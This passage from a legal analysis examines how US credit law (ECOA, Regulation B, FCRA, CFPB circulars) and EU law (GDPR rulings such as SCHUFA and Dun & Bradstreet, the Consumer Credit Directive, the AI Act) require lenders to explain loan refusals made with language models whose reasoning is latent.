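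The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. This seems to leave room for feature attribution, but similarity is hard to test on a language model. The model doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender can't run either of the two methods for comparison. The lender could test the attribution tool on a scorecard instead, but agreement there wouldn't prove that the tool was accurate on the language model.

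### Whether a language model scores or judges

The commentary has separate rules for credit scoring systems and judgmental systems, and its drafters evidently had in mind points tables and loan officers. Regulation B defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness mechanically, using key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. A stricter category covers systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, a system must meet four conditions:

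1. It rests on data that compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
2. Its developers built it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes.
3. They developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
4. Someone revalidates it periodically and adjusts it if its predictions get worse.

Regulation B treats every system outside this stricter category as judgmental, so its definitions of credit scoring systems and judgmental systems overlap. A mechanical system that nobody has validated against repayment data meets both definitions, and a general-purpose language model may well do so too.

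| How the lender uses the language model | Likely classification | What the reasons must relate to |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it on past loans, validates it and refuses applicants below a cut-off | Credit scoring | Only factors actually scored, with no principal reason left out |
| Gives it the application and the lending policy, and follows its verdict | Judgmental by definition, though mechanical | Factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker actually reviewed |
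| Has it write a memo for a loan officer, who decides | Judgmental | Factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed |
| Has it read payslips and pass figures to a scorecard, which decides | Credit scoring | Factors on the scorecard |
| Uses a scorecard first, then the model or an officer for borderline cases | Combined | Factors from both stages, if the refusal follows a borderline score |

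The rules fit worst when a general-purpose model decides alone. For a judgmental system, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but here no person reviewed anything. A lender might argue that the model takes the person's place and reviewed the whole application because it processed every word. That reading would let the lender cite almost anything in the file. However, the lender would still have to give the principal reasons, which depend on what influenced the decision, not just on what the model received. The general rule on accuracy also covers both kinds of system. So whether the system counts as judgmental probably matters less for the content of the letter than it first appears.

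Putting a loan officer in charge solves the problem only if the officer actually makes the decision. If the officer checks the payslips and the credit file and refuses the loan because of the 47% ratio, that ratio is the reason, however the model arrived at its recommendation. But an officer who follows every recommendation without opening the file can say only that the system advised against the loan, which is not a specific reason.

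A model that only prepares figures for a scorecard raises fewer legal difficulties, perhaps too few. If it misreads a payslip and produces a debt ratio of 47% when the true ratio is 37%, a letter naming the debt ratio is still accurate, because the scorecard did score that factor. Section 1002.9 does not require the lender to explain how it obtained the figure, so the duty largely does not cover latent reasoning that feeds a scorecard. The applicant at least learns from the letter that the debt ratio mattered, but may not realise that the figure is wrong if the letter leaves out the 47%.

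A lender can also limit the uncertainty by adopting a rule of automatic refusal. When a lender turns people down because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, the commentary requires it to disclose that fact. If the hypothetical lender rejects every application with a ratio above 43% before running any model, the ratio is clearly the reason. But if it rejects an application based on the model's output and then notices that the ratio was also too high, the ratio is an after-the-fact justification and may not be the actual reason.

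A system's classification also affects how it may use an applicant's age. Only a system in the stricter statistical category may use age directly as a predictive factor, and it may not count being 62 or older against the applicant. In a judgmental system, the lender may consider age only to assess a relevant aspect of creditworthiness, such as how close the applicant is to retirement. A lender that gives a general-purpose model a whole file containing a date of birth would have trouble showing that the model used age only for that purpose.

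### Credit scores under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that discloses the key factors that lowered a credit score to list them in order of their effect. The list normally has at most four factors, though the number of enquiries can be added. The CFPB (2024) noted in a circular on refusal notices that the FCRA also covers employers, landlords and insurers, whereas ECOA covers only creditors.

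The hypothetical applicant could receive two different lists of reasons. US credit files record accounts and enquiries but not normally income, so a score based on the file can't reflect the applicant's 47% debt ratio. The score notice might list short credit history and recent enquiries, while the lender's letter lists the debt ratio first. Both can be correct, because the notice explains the score and the letter explains the refusal. The commentary on Regulation B therefore doesn't let a lender send the score factors in place of its own reasons.

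The FCRA requires less disclosure when a language model reads the credit file directly and the lender uses no credit score. The lender then owes the applicant only the basic notice about the file and the applicant's rights to check it, with no list of factors. The National Consumer Law Center stresses that the FCRA, unlike ECOA, does not require a lender to state the reasons for its decision.

A model's verdict on a complete credit application looks more like an element of the underwriting decision than a credit score. The statute defines a credit score as a number or category that a statistical tool or modelling system produces to predict credit behaviour. That wording seems broad enough to cover the verdict, but the definition excludes other elements of the underwriting decision.

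An applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history. A lender that obtained the history in a consumer report must tell the applicant which company supplied the report. An applicant who uploaded rent receipts instead would get no such notice, even if the model gave the receipts the same weight. ECOA requires the lender to state its principal reasons in both cases.

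### The regulator's changing position

The CFPB first addressed AI models in detail in a 2020 blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, which was friendly to lenders. The post emphasised that they need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, or use any particular list of reasons. The CFPB also invited them to apply for programmes that could protect them from liability while they tested new kinds of notice.

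The post was less reassuring than its tone suggests. In it, the CFPB described this flexibility as useful for models "where the variables and key reasons are known", but a lender may not know these when a language model makes the decision. The CFPB also said it wanted to explore the accuracy of explanation methods, particularly for deep learning, which language models use. It acknowledged that lenders might be unsure how to apply the 1982 methods to AI.

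In May 2022 the CFPB took a stricter line in Circular 2022-03, saying that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusals, as the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains that the circular applied even to models so opaque that the lender couldn't identify the reasons. Lenders also remained responsible for notices when a third party supplied the model, according to the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*. A lender whose provider withheld the chain of thought would therefore have had no defence.

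In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB observed that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that relies on them must still be able to validate their accuracy. It added that this may not be possible with less interpretable models. This was the CFPB's most direct answer to whether a reconstruction is adequate. It falls between Rudin's position and that of the Wells Fargo researchers, because it allows reconstructions in principle but accepts that some models may be too opaque for a lender to use. The CFPB didn't say how accurate an explanation has to be or which test a lender should use, and Shanklin and colleagues later showed how much can depend on the choice of test.

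The CFPB's Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, addresses how precisely lenders must state their reasons. In one example, an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession. The lender would have to name the profession. A letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because of its connection with future earnings.

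Suppose a model with latent reasoning reads the hypothetical applicant's job title, represents something like "unstable income" in its internal states, and refuses the loan. On the CFPB's reasoning, the lender should cite the job title, which is in the application, rather than the intermediate idea. The lender wouldn't need to translate the internal states into words, but it would need to establish that the job title, not the 47% ratio, led to the refusal.

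In the circular, the CFPB also made that task harder by asking for detail. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to give the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague. The CFPB reasoned that because lenders don't have to explain why a factor matters, they need to be especially clear about what the factor is. If a language model's refusal is based on pawnshop payments in a bank statement, a tool that attributes the refusal to "the bank statement" would not be precise enough.

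The CFPB added a warning to its 2020 post that the description of the law there was incomplete. The warning refers readers to Circular 2022-03, which is no longer in effect. On 12 May 2025 the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars on refusal notices and, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the circular that established the series.

In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought gave three reasons for withdrawing guidance documents. He said that the agency would issue guidance only when it was necessary and reduced the burden on business, that it was cutting back enforcement and so needed less guidance, and that nobody had relied on the documents in a way that justified keeping them. Vought called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said the CFPB would not enforce or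 rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

The National Consumer Law Center (2025) reads the withdrawal as a pause, not a change in the law. ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary remained in force, and the CFPB can't easily withdraw the regulation or the commentary because both went through public consultation. The organisation adds that judges can still adopt a withdrawn circular's reasoning if they find it persuasive. The notice doesn't specifically criticise the circulars on AI. The organisation slightly overstates this by claiming that the notice criticised no specific interpretation, since a footnote criticises an advisory opinion on fees for account information.

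The organisation represents consumers and has an interest in this reading, but it is right on the main point. The duty to describe the actual factors comes from the commentary, and the ban on simply ticking the closest listed reason comes from the notes to the sample forms. Neither has an exception for complicated models. The explicit instruction to validate post-hoc explanations has weaker support because it appeared only in the withdrawn circular. A court could still derive it from the accuracy requirement, since a lender that has never checked its explanations can hardly know they are accurate. A lender could reply that the commentary accepts "various methods" and doesn't mention validation.

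Regulation B has since changed in other respects. The law firm Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) describes amendments on small-business lending deadlines, special credit programmes and disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral policy can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group. These amendments do not concern the statement of reasons, but any narrowing of disparate impact claims would make accurate letters more important, because applicants would depend more on evidence of what the lender actually considered.

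### Who checks whether the reasons are true

Refused applicants can't easily tell when a stated reason is inaccurate. An applicant whose letter cites a high debt ratio can confirm that the ratio is high, but can't see whether the model relied on it. An examiner with access to the model could test whether it did.

CFPB examiners had begun to do so before the withdrawal. A special edition of *Supervisory Highlights* published in January 2025 described lenders whose credit scoring models used more than a thousand inputs. The examiners told lenders to test and validate the methods they used to pick the principal reasons. Because this happened through supervision, no court ruled on how accurate the reasons must be.

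Public cases about the accuracy of an AI model's reasons are hard to find. The CFPB supported its example about shopping habits with the Federal Trade Commission's 2008 complaint against the card company CompuCredit. The commission alleged that CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit limits partly because they used their cards at places such as pawnshops and nightclubs, but the case was about deceptive marketing, not refusal notices. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over its AI underwriting, but those allegations were mainly about discrimination.

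Many bodies also share responsibility for enforcement. When the CFPB withdrew its guidance, it said that the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice, banking regulators and the states could act in its place. State legislatures are adding their own rules, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado's rules cover financial services beyond the original lending decision.

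The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, on 4 November 2026. The title comes from the current US administration's term for AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework as a guide to assessing AI in banks' ordinary business, including credit decisions. Examiners are to look more closely where a failure would have serious consequences. Banks may classify their uses of AI by those consequences, by how much agency they give the AI and by how much human oversight remains, rather than by how technically sophisticated the system is.

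Under that approach, a bank wouldn't face more scrutiny simply because its model uses latent reasoning, but it might if it let the model refuse loans without human review. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, so it can't replace the withdrawn circulars as a statement of what a refusal letter must contain. It also doesn't apply to lenders outside the OCC's supervision, such as many online lenders.

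Officials at the Federal Reserve, which also supervises banks, have concentrated on the information used in a decision. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr had warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A lender could accurately name "rental history" in its letter and still miss this problem.

Applicants can also sue under ECOA for actual damages, punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case, and legal fees. The National Consumer Law Center points out, however, that many courts have held that consumers can't sue over missing notices under the FCRA. Federal Reserve examiners listed failures to send these notices among the most common consumer compliance violations in 2022.

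A lender whose explanation tool gives wrong reasons might rely on Regulation B's exception for inadvertent errors. The exception covers mechanical, electronic and clerical errors that were unintentional and happened despite reasonable procedures to avoid them. A software fault that attached the wrong letter to one application would probably qualify. A method that regularly names the wrong factors is much harder to fit within the exception, particularly if the lender never tested it.

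Any such dispute would depend on what the lender had kept. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, the information they used to evaluate them and the statements of reasons for 25 months. That requirement does not clearly cover a model's internal states or a copy of the model. If the provider has replaced the model by the time the hypothetical applicant sues, the lender may still have the application and the letter but be unable to rerun that model to check whether the letter was true.

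## European data protection, consumer credit and AI law: what must be explained

US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The main European duty, in the GDPR, depends on whether the decision was automated, so a lender has to establish that before working out what it must explain. Newer EU rules on consumer credit and AI fill some of the gaps, but they describe the explanation in different words.

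### How the right to an explanation became settled

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a lender relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the applicant ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 12 requires that information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

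The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 of the regulation's preamble but in none of these articles. The preamble guides interpretation but doesn't create rights by itself. In 2017 Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that no such right existed, because legislators had left it out of the binding text, and that Article 15 required only a general description of how a system works. Selbst and Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights.

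Richard de la Tour (2024), the advocate general in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, cited all three articles and took a position close to that of Selbst and Powles. An advocate general advises the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) by proposing a ruling. The Court agreed in February 2025 that the right exists. By then a Dutch appeal court had applied Article 15(1)(h) to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and the CJEU had ruled on what counts as an automated decision.

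### When a score is itself a decision

That ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

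The Court held that Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. A credit score meets all three conditions when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low. SCHUFA was therefore making automated decisions, even though the banks issued the refusals.

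The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally doesn't have the information. A similar gap arises when a lender uses a language model whose provider withholds the chain of thought, but the Court's solution fits less well there. SCHUFA compiled its own data and sold its own scores, which made it a controller. A provider that runs a model only on a lender's instructions is normally a processor, and the duty to explain stays with the lender. Article 28 of the GDPR requires processors to help controllers answer requests from individuals, as far as possible, which gives the lender some leverage over the provider.

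The judgment also weakens the defence that a person made the final decision. If a loan officer draws strongly on a model's recommendation, the recommendation may be an automated decision. The Court was considering a score from a separate company, so the judgment doesn't automatically extend to this situation. However, DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority compared AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions with credit agencies.

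Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant doesn't invoke it. A lender that uses a model to refuse loans automatically therefore needs one of the exceptions. Without one, the refusal is unlawful even if the lender explains it fully.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed her more information, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had already provided enough.

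CK appealed to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to specify what she should receive. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose other people's results from the same calculation so that CK could check the information. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases.

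The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach that result. The right's main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

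#### Why the algorithm is not enough

The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. This slightly helps a lender whose model uses latent reasoning, since handing over a record of the model's steps would not have been enough anyway. Thousands of words of raw chain of thought would probably fail the same test, and so would a file of hidden states. But without a readable record, the lender loses material it might have used to write a short explanation.

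The applicant must also be able to understand which personal data the lender used. The lender can't avoid explaining its decision by saying that the operations are complex or that nobody knows how its model reasons.

The GDPR's duty to explain covers earlier steps in a decision than the American duty does. If a language model only reads payslips and calculates the debt ratio for a scorecard, the American duty largely leaves it out. Under the GDPR, the procedure that turned the applicant's data into a refusal arguably includes reading the payslips, so the lender should at least disclose that a model calculated the ratio and which documents it used.

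#### What different data would have changed

The Court suggested that, in a case of profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A lender can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation without reading the model's internal states. It can run the application again with a ratio of 42%, then with a longer credit history, then with no recent enquiries, and report which changes would have led to approval.

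The suggestion is tentative, since the Court wrote only that the national court "could" accept this kind of information. The Court was discussing a credit profile, not a language model, and it left open how many variations the controller has to test. A lender that reported only the effect of a lower ratio might never discover that removing the applicant's postcode would also have changed the result.

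#### Trade secrets

A controller that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. The Court held that the GDPR precludes a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

A lender therefore can't reject a request merely because its provider regards the chain of thought as confidential. With latent reasoning, there is no text to submit. The lender or provider could instead give an authority's experts access to the model to test, but the judgment doesn't discuss this.

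An applicant may also be able to obtain a stored chain of thought under the general right of access, which covers personal data whether or not the decision was automated. If the text discusses the applicant's income or habits, it is probably personal data. The CJEU treated CK's real credit profile similarly. If the problem was that she had never seen it, the remedy was access to the profile itself. This argument is untested for chains of thought, and it gives companies a reason not to store them. For latent reasoning, it would help only if someone had saved the internal states, and the lender would still have to make them intelligible.

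### Whether a reconstruction explains what was "actually applied"

The words "actually applied" matter most for latent reasoning. The GDPR clearly allows a lender to write its explanation after the decision, because applicants usually ask for one only after a refusal. It is less clear whether the explanation may be an approximation. The hypothetical lender could offer any of three accounts.

1. **The lending policy.** The letter says that the applicant's 47% ratio exceeds the lender's limit of 43%, although nobody knows whether the model applied that limit.
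2. **A substitute model.** The lender trains a simple scorecard to imitate the language model's past decisions and reports where the applicant lost points on it.
3. **A rerun.** The lender changes the ratio to 42%, runs the same model again and reports that it now approves the loan.

The policy letter is the easiest to reject. It resembles Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting, which didn't fit the result. The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles behind the actual profiling, and any difference between its result and the one the agency had given CK. A lender whose model never applied the 43% limit can't satisfy Article 15(1)(h) by citing it, however reasonable the limit is. This is a problem for Górski's view that people are owed a justification, unless the lender also gives an account of the model.

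The substitute scorecard also describes a different calculation from the one the lender used to refuse the loan, so its principles, read literally, are not the ones the lender applied. The lender could answer that the Court wants a simplified account, and that every simplification leaves something out. But Rudin objects that a substitute may be wrong about this applicant, whereas a simplification can still be true of the decision it describes. The judgment doesn't mention any acceptable rate of error.

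The rerun is easier to defend because it shows how the deciding model behaves. It shows the effect of the ratio but not why the ratio mattered, though the Court's suggestion about varied data implies that this can be enough. The lender has to use the same version of the model with the same settings. It also has to account for chance, because language models often choose among likely words at random, and the looped model built by Geiping and colleagues starts each computation from a random state. If the unchanged application succeeds in three out of ten reruns, chance was part of the procedure the lender applied, and an honest explanation would have to include that.

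Richard de la Tour went further in his opinion, saying that people should be able to check that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result, and that the controller should disclose how it weighted its criteria. The CJEU adopted much of his reasoning but didn't repeat those words, and it didn't grant the expert's request for comparable cases. The Court may have thought that "actually applied" already covered the causal link, or it may not have wanted to promise applicants the means to verify it.

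Even so, the lender can't leave its explanation unchecked. The CJEU noted in SCHUFA that a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, which include transparency. A lender that has never compared its explanations with its model's behaviour would struggle to do that. The GDPR therefore gives some support to a validation requirement like the one the CFPB dropped in the United States, although no EU court has specified a test.

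"Actually applied" most plausibly rules out an explanation that is false for the decision in question, but not every reconstructed explanation. On this reading, a lender can give a short account of which data mattered and how, provided it is true of the model that made the decision. "Procedure and principles" could also be read more strictly to mean more than the influence of inputs, so that a lender who can describe only that influence has not explained the procedure. The Court had no reason to decide this in CK's case, because the score came from a formula that the expert expected the agency to be able to disclose.

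The CJEU's earlier judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) supports the stricter side. It concerned an EU directive under which authorities screen air passengers' data against criteria set in advance. The Court held that the directive doesn't permit self-learning AI systems that can change those criteria without human involvement. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective legal remedy. Górski cites the case as a recognition that AI can produce decisions nobody can trace. But the case concerned state surveillance and depended on the directive's own requirement of predetermined criteria, so it doesn't prohibit a private lender from using an opaque model.

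### How courts and authorities have applied the judgment

Authorities have generally read the duty to explain as demanding. Less than two weeks after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) sent a circular to the trade body for financial service providers, telling firms to expect a high standard. It said that a blanket description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that the answer had to address the individual's own case. It warned that it could fine firms that failed to comply.

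A September 2025 decision, published in redacted form by the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025), concerned a credit score and an energy supplier's automated decision about a contract. It gave the scoring company four weeks to disclose which of the complainant's data it used, the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score, and the significance of each input. A lender with a scorecard could comply with such an order without much trouble. A lender using latent reasoning could list the inputs, but would have to estimate the significance of each and could describe the statistical principles only in very general terms.

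The most detailed application so far came from the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which had referred the SCHUFA case to the CJEU. The applicant had sought a €5,000 loan, and SCHUFA had given her a score of 85.96%, which the bank treated as a significantly increased to high risk. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA has to:

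- identify the data it used and explain why they help to predict creditworthiness
- rank the factors by their influence on the score, starting with the strongest
- explain how changes to individual items of data would alter the score
- explain why 85.96% counted as such a high risk

SCHUFA may keep secret its formula, the make-up of its comparison groups and the interactions between factors. That exception could hide joint effects like the one in Shanklin and colleagues' credit example, where the two factors most worth correcting ranked last. However, the Wiesbaden court also required SCHUFA to say what each change would do, which would have revealed those two factors. A ranking together with the effect of each change is therefore more informative than the list of principal reasons that US law requires.

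Both parts are possible for a language model in principle, since a lender can rerun it with altered data. The requirement to explain why a factor predicts creditworthiness is harder to meet. SCHUFA can point to the repayment records it used to build its scores, whereas a lender using a general-purpose model may have no comparable evidence. The ruling was open to appeal, and it let the Hessian data protection authority choose how to enforce it. PPC Land also reports that an Austrian federal court ruled in August 2025 that the credit agency KSV1870 had to explain the procedures it had actually applied.

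Hamburg's data protection authority has already fined a company €492,000 for poor explanations. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications from people with good credit, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025). When the applicants asked why, it gave answers that datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes as boilerplate. The case shows that authorities will punish an empty explanation, but not how they would treat a detailed one that turned out to be wrong.

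Courts disagree more about whether there was an automated decision to explain. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that the regional court in Bamberg inferred from banks' letters and the score's commercial use that SCHUFA's score clearly determined decisions, even if it wasn't the only reason for them. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a judgment from another Bavarian regional court, went further. When a business pays for a credit agency's services, the court presumes that the score decisively influenced the business's decision unless the agency rebuts the presumption. The court also required an explanation of which inputs had an effect, how, and with what weight.

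Other courts put the burden on the applicant. In *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025), the higher regional court OLG München took the view that someone who wants to stop an agency from scoring them altogether must prove that the conditions of Article 22 are met in their own case. LG München II (2025), a regional court, found no duty to explain the logic of a score where there was no automated decision, and accepted that the agency could keep its algorithm secret. This is closer to the old German law, under which the Federal Court of Justice held in 2014 that the score formula and the weights were trade secrets that took priority over transparency (Blasek, 2025).

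The Munich ruling on secrecy conflicts with Dun & Bradstreet less than it seems to, because the CJEU doesn't require disclosure of the full algorithm either. The LG München II also held that a mere suspicion that an answer is incomplete or inaccurate doesn't entitle someone to further information. That holding could matter more for latent reasoning, because an applicant who receives a fluent but false explanation will rarely have more than a suspicion.

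Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled in June that Article 15(1)(h) applies only if there was a specific automated decision with a significant effect on the person. The case concerned a credit score that a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The court agreed with the credit agency that it was not enough that the score might have contributed to such a decision at some point. It set aside the judgment in the individual's favour because the lower court hadn't established that any such decision took place.

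This threshold is a problem for applicants who don't know how a language model contributed to their refusal. If the lender writes only that an officer reviewed the application, the applicant may be unable to show that the officer relied on the model. The applicant can ask whether the lender makes automated decisions, but the lender initially decides how to describe its own procedure.

### Consumer credit and the AI Act

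The revised Consumer Credit Directive largely avoids this problem. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, so it covers a loan officer who uses a model's advice as well as a model that decides alone. EU countries have had to apply their national versions only since 20 November 2026, so courts have had hardly any time to interpret them.

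The directive gives consumers a right to human intervention, which includes an explanation that must cover the logic and significance of the automated processing. Consumers can also express their view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Someone at the lender therefore has to be able to explain the refusal and reconsider it. If that person reassesses the hypothetical application and refuses it because of the 47% ratio, the lender can state the reason for the new decision, and it matters less if the original refusal remains unexplained.

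The phrase "actually applied" comes from the CJEU's reading of the GDPR and doesn't appear in the directive. But the directive uses the GDPR's terms "logic" and "significance", so courts will probably read the two together. A false account of why the lender considered someone a poor risk would also hardly explain the assessment.

Another paragraph of the same article restricts what the lender may consider. As Górski points out, the assessment must be based on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and that information must be necessary and proportionate. A lender that gives a language model a whole bank statement would find it hard to show that payments to a church or a clinic did not affect the result. The lender can solve much of this problem by removing such data before giving the statement to the model.

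Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right that applies more widely but is vaguer about what must be explained. The high-risk systems it covers include those that assess people's creditworthiness, and the decision doesn't have to be solely automated. However, the deployer has to explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not the system's logic. A lender might comply by writing that a language model recommended refusal, that an officer reviewed and followed the recommendation, and that the main elements were the debt ratio and the recent enquiries. Of the three European rights, this is probably the easiest to satisfy when the model's reasoning is latent, although the lender still has to find out what the main elements were.

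Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere. Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring because the Consumer Credit Directive does. This is mostly right for ordinary consumer loans but too broad for credit in general, because the directive excludes mortgages and the GDPR's right applies only to automated decisions.

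| How the lender decides | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model refuses a consumer loan by itself | Applies | Applies | Largely displaced by the other two |
| An officer refuses a consumer loan after considering a model's advice | Applies only if the officer drew strongly on the advice | Applies | Largely displaced by the directive |
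| An officer refuses a mortgage after considering a model's advice | Applies only if the officer drew strongly on the advice | Does not apply | Applies, unless the GDPR already gives the right |

Compliance with the AI Act does not replace compliance with the GDPR. The Datenschutzbehörde stresses that people keep their data protection rights when an organisation uses an AI system. It also stresses that the AI Act does not in principle provide a legal basis for processing personal data.

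### Timetables and proposed changes

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 begins to apply. Under the AI Act's original timetable, both Article 86 and the main rules for listed high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for listed systems, which are in Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the delay covers only Chapter III, the right in Article 86 already applies.

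A lender could reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in Chapter III. On that reading, no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the Article 86 right applies to none before then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, which anyone can read. The lender's argument is reasonable, but a careful deployer would not rely on it. Because of the Consumer Credit Directive, the dispute makes little practical difference to the hypothetical consumer loan.

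In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which organisations may take automated decisions. The proposal would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. This would make automated refusals easier for lenders to justify, but they would still have to give meaningful information about the logic involved. Another proposed change would let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Lenders might try to use this against applicants who want an explanation in order to sue.

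These amendments are unlikely to become law soon. In its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) noted that the wider package goes well beyond technical adjustments and expected the Parliament and the Council to negotiate for at least two to three years. On that forecast, the present Article 22 will remain in force until at least the end of 2027.

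### What a lender can demand from its provider

All three European rights bind the lender, which may depend on a provider that does not disclose its model's reasoning. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as the lender, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, where applicable, the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. They must also explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

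Article 13 does not entitle a lender to a chain of thought that the provider withholds. The provider could argue that a summary and a list of influential inputs make the output interpretable enough. It could also rely on the words "where applicable" to say that its system has no explanatory capacity, although a credit-scoring system with none would have trouble meeting the general transparency requirement. Górski notes that the article governs relations between providers and deployers and gives nothing directly to consumers. The 2026 amendments postponed its application to December 2027.

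Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A lender that adapts a general-purpose language model for credit decisions would therefore have to satisfy Article 13 itself. The model's developer would owe the lender only the documentation required for general-purpose models, which covers the model's capabilities and limitations but protects trade secrets.

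Article 25 offers some help here. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. A lender in this position could use that requirement to negotiate for:

- the stored chain of thought, or at least access for an auditor or authority
- continued access to the exact version of the model that made each decision
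- the settings and random starting values needed to repeat a decision
- notice before the developer changes the model or moves more of its reasoning into latent form

When a model's reasoning is latent, being able to rerun a decision is probably more useful to a lender than any text the provider could supply, because the lender needs to rerun the decision to check which changes would have led to approval. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get this ability from a large developer. In that case, a model with downloadable weights has a legal advantage, because the lender can keep its own copy.

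### The United Kingdom

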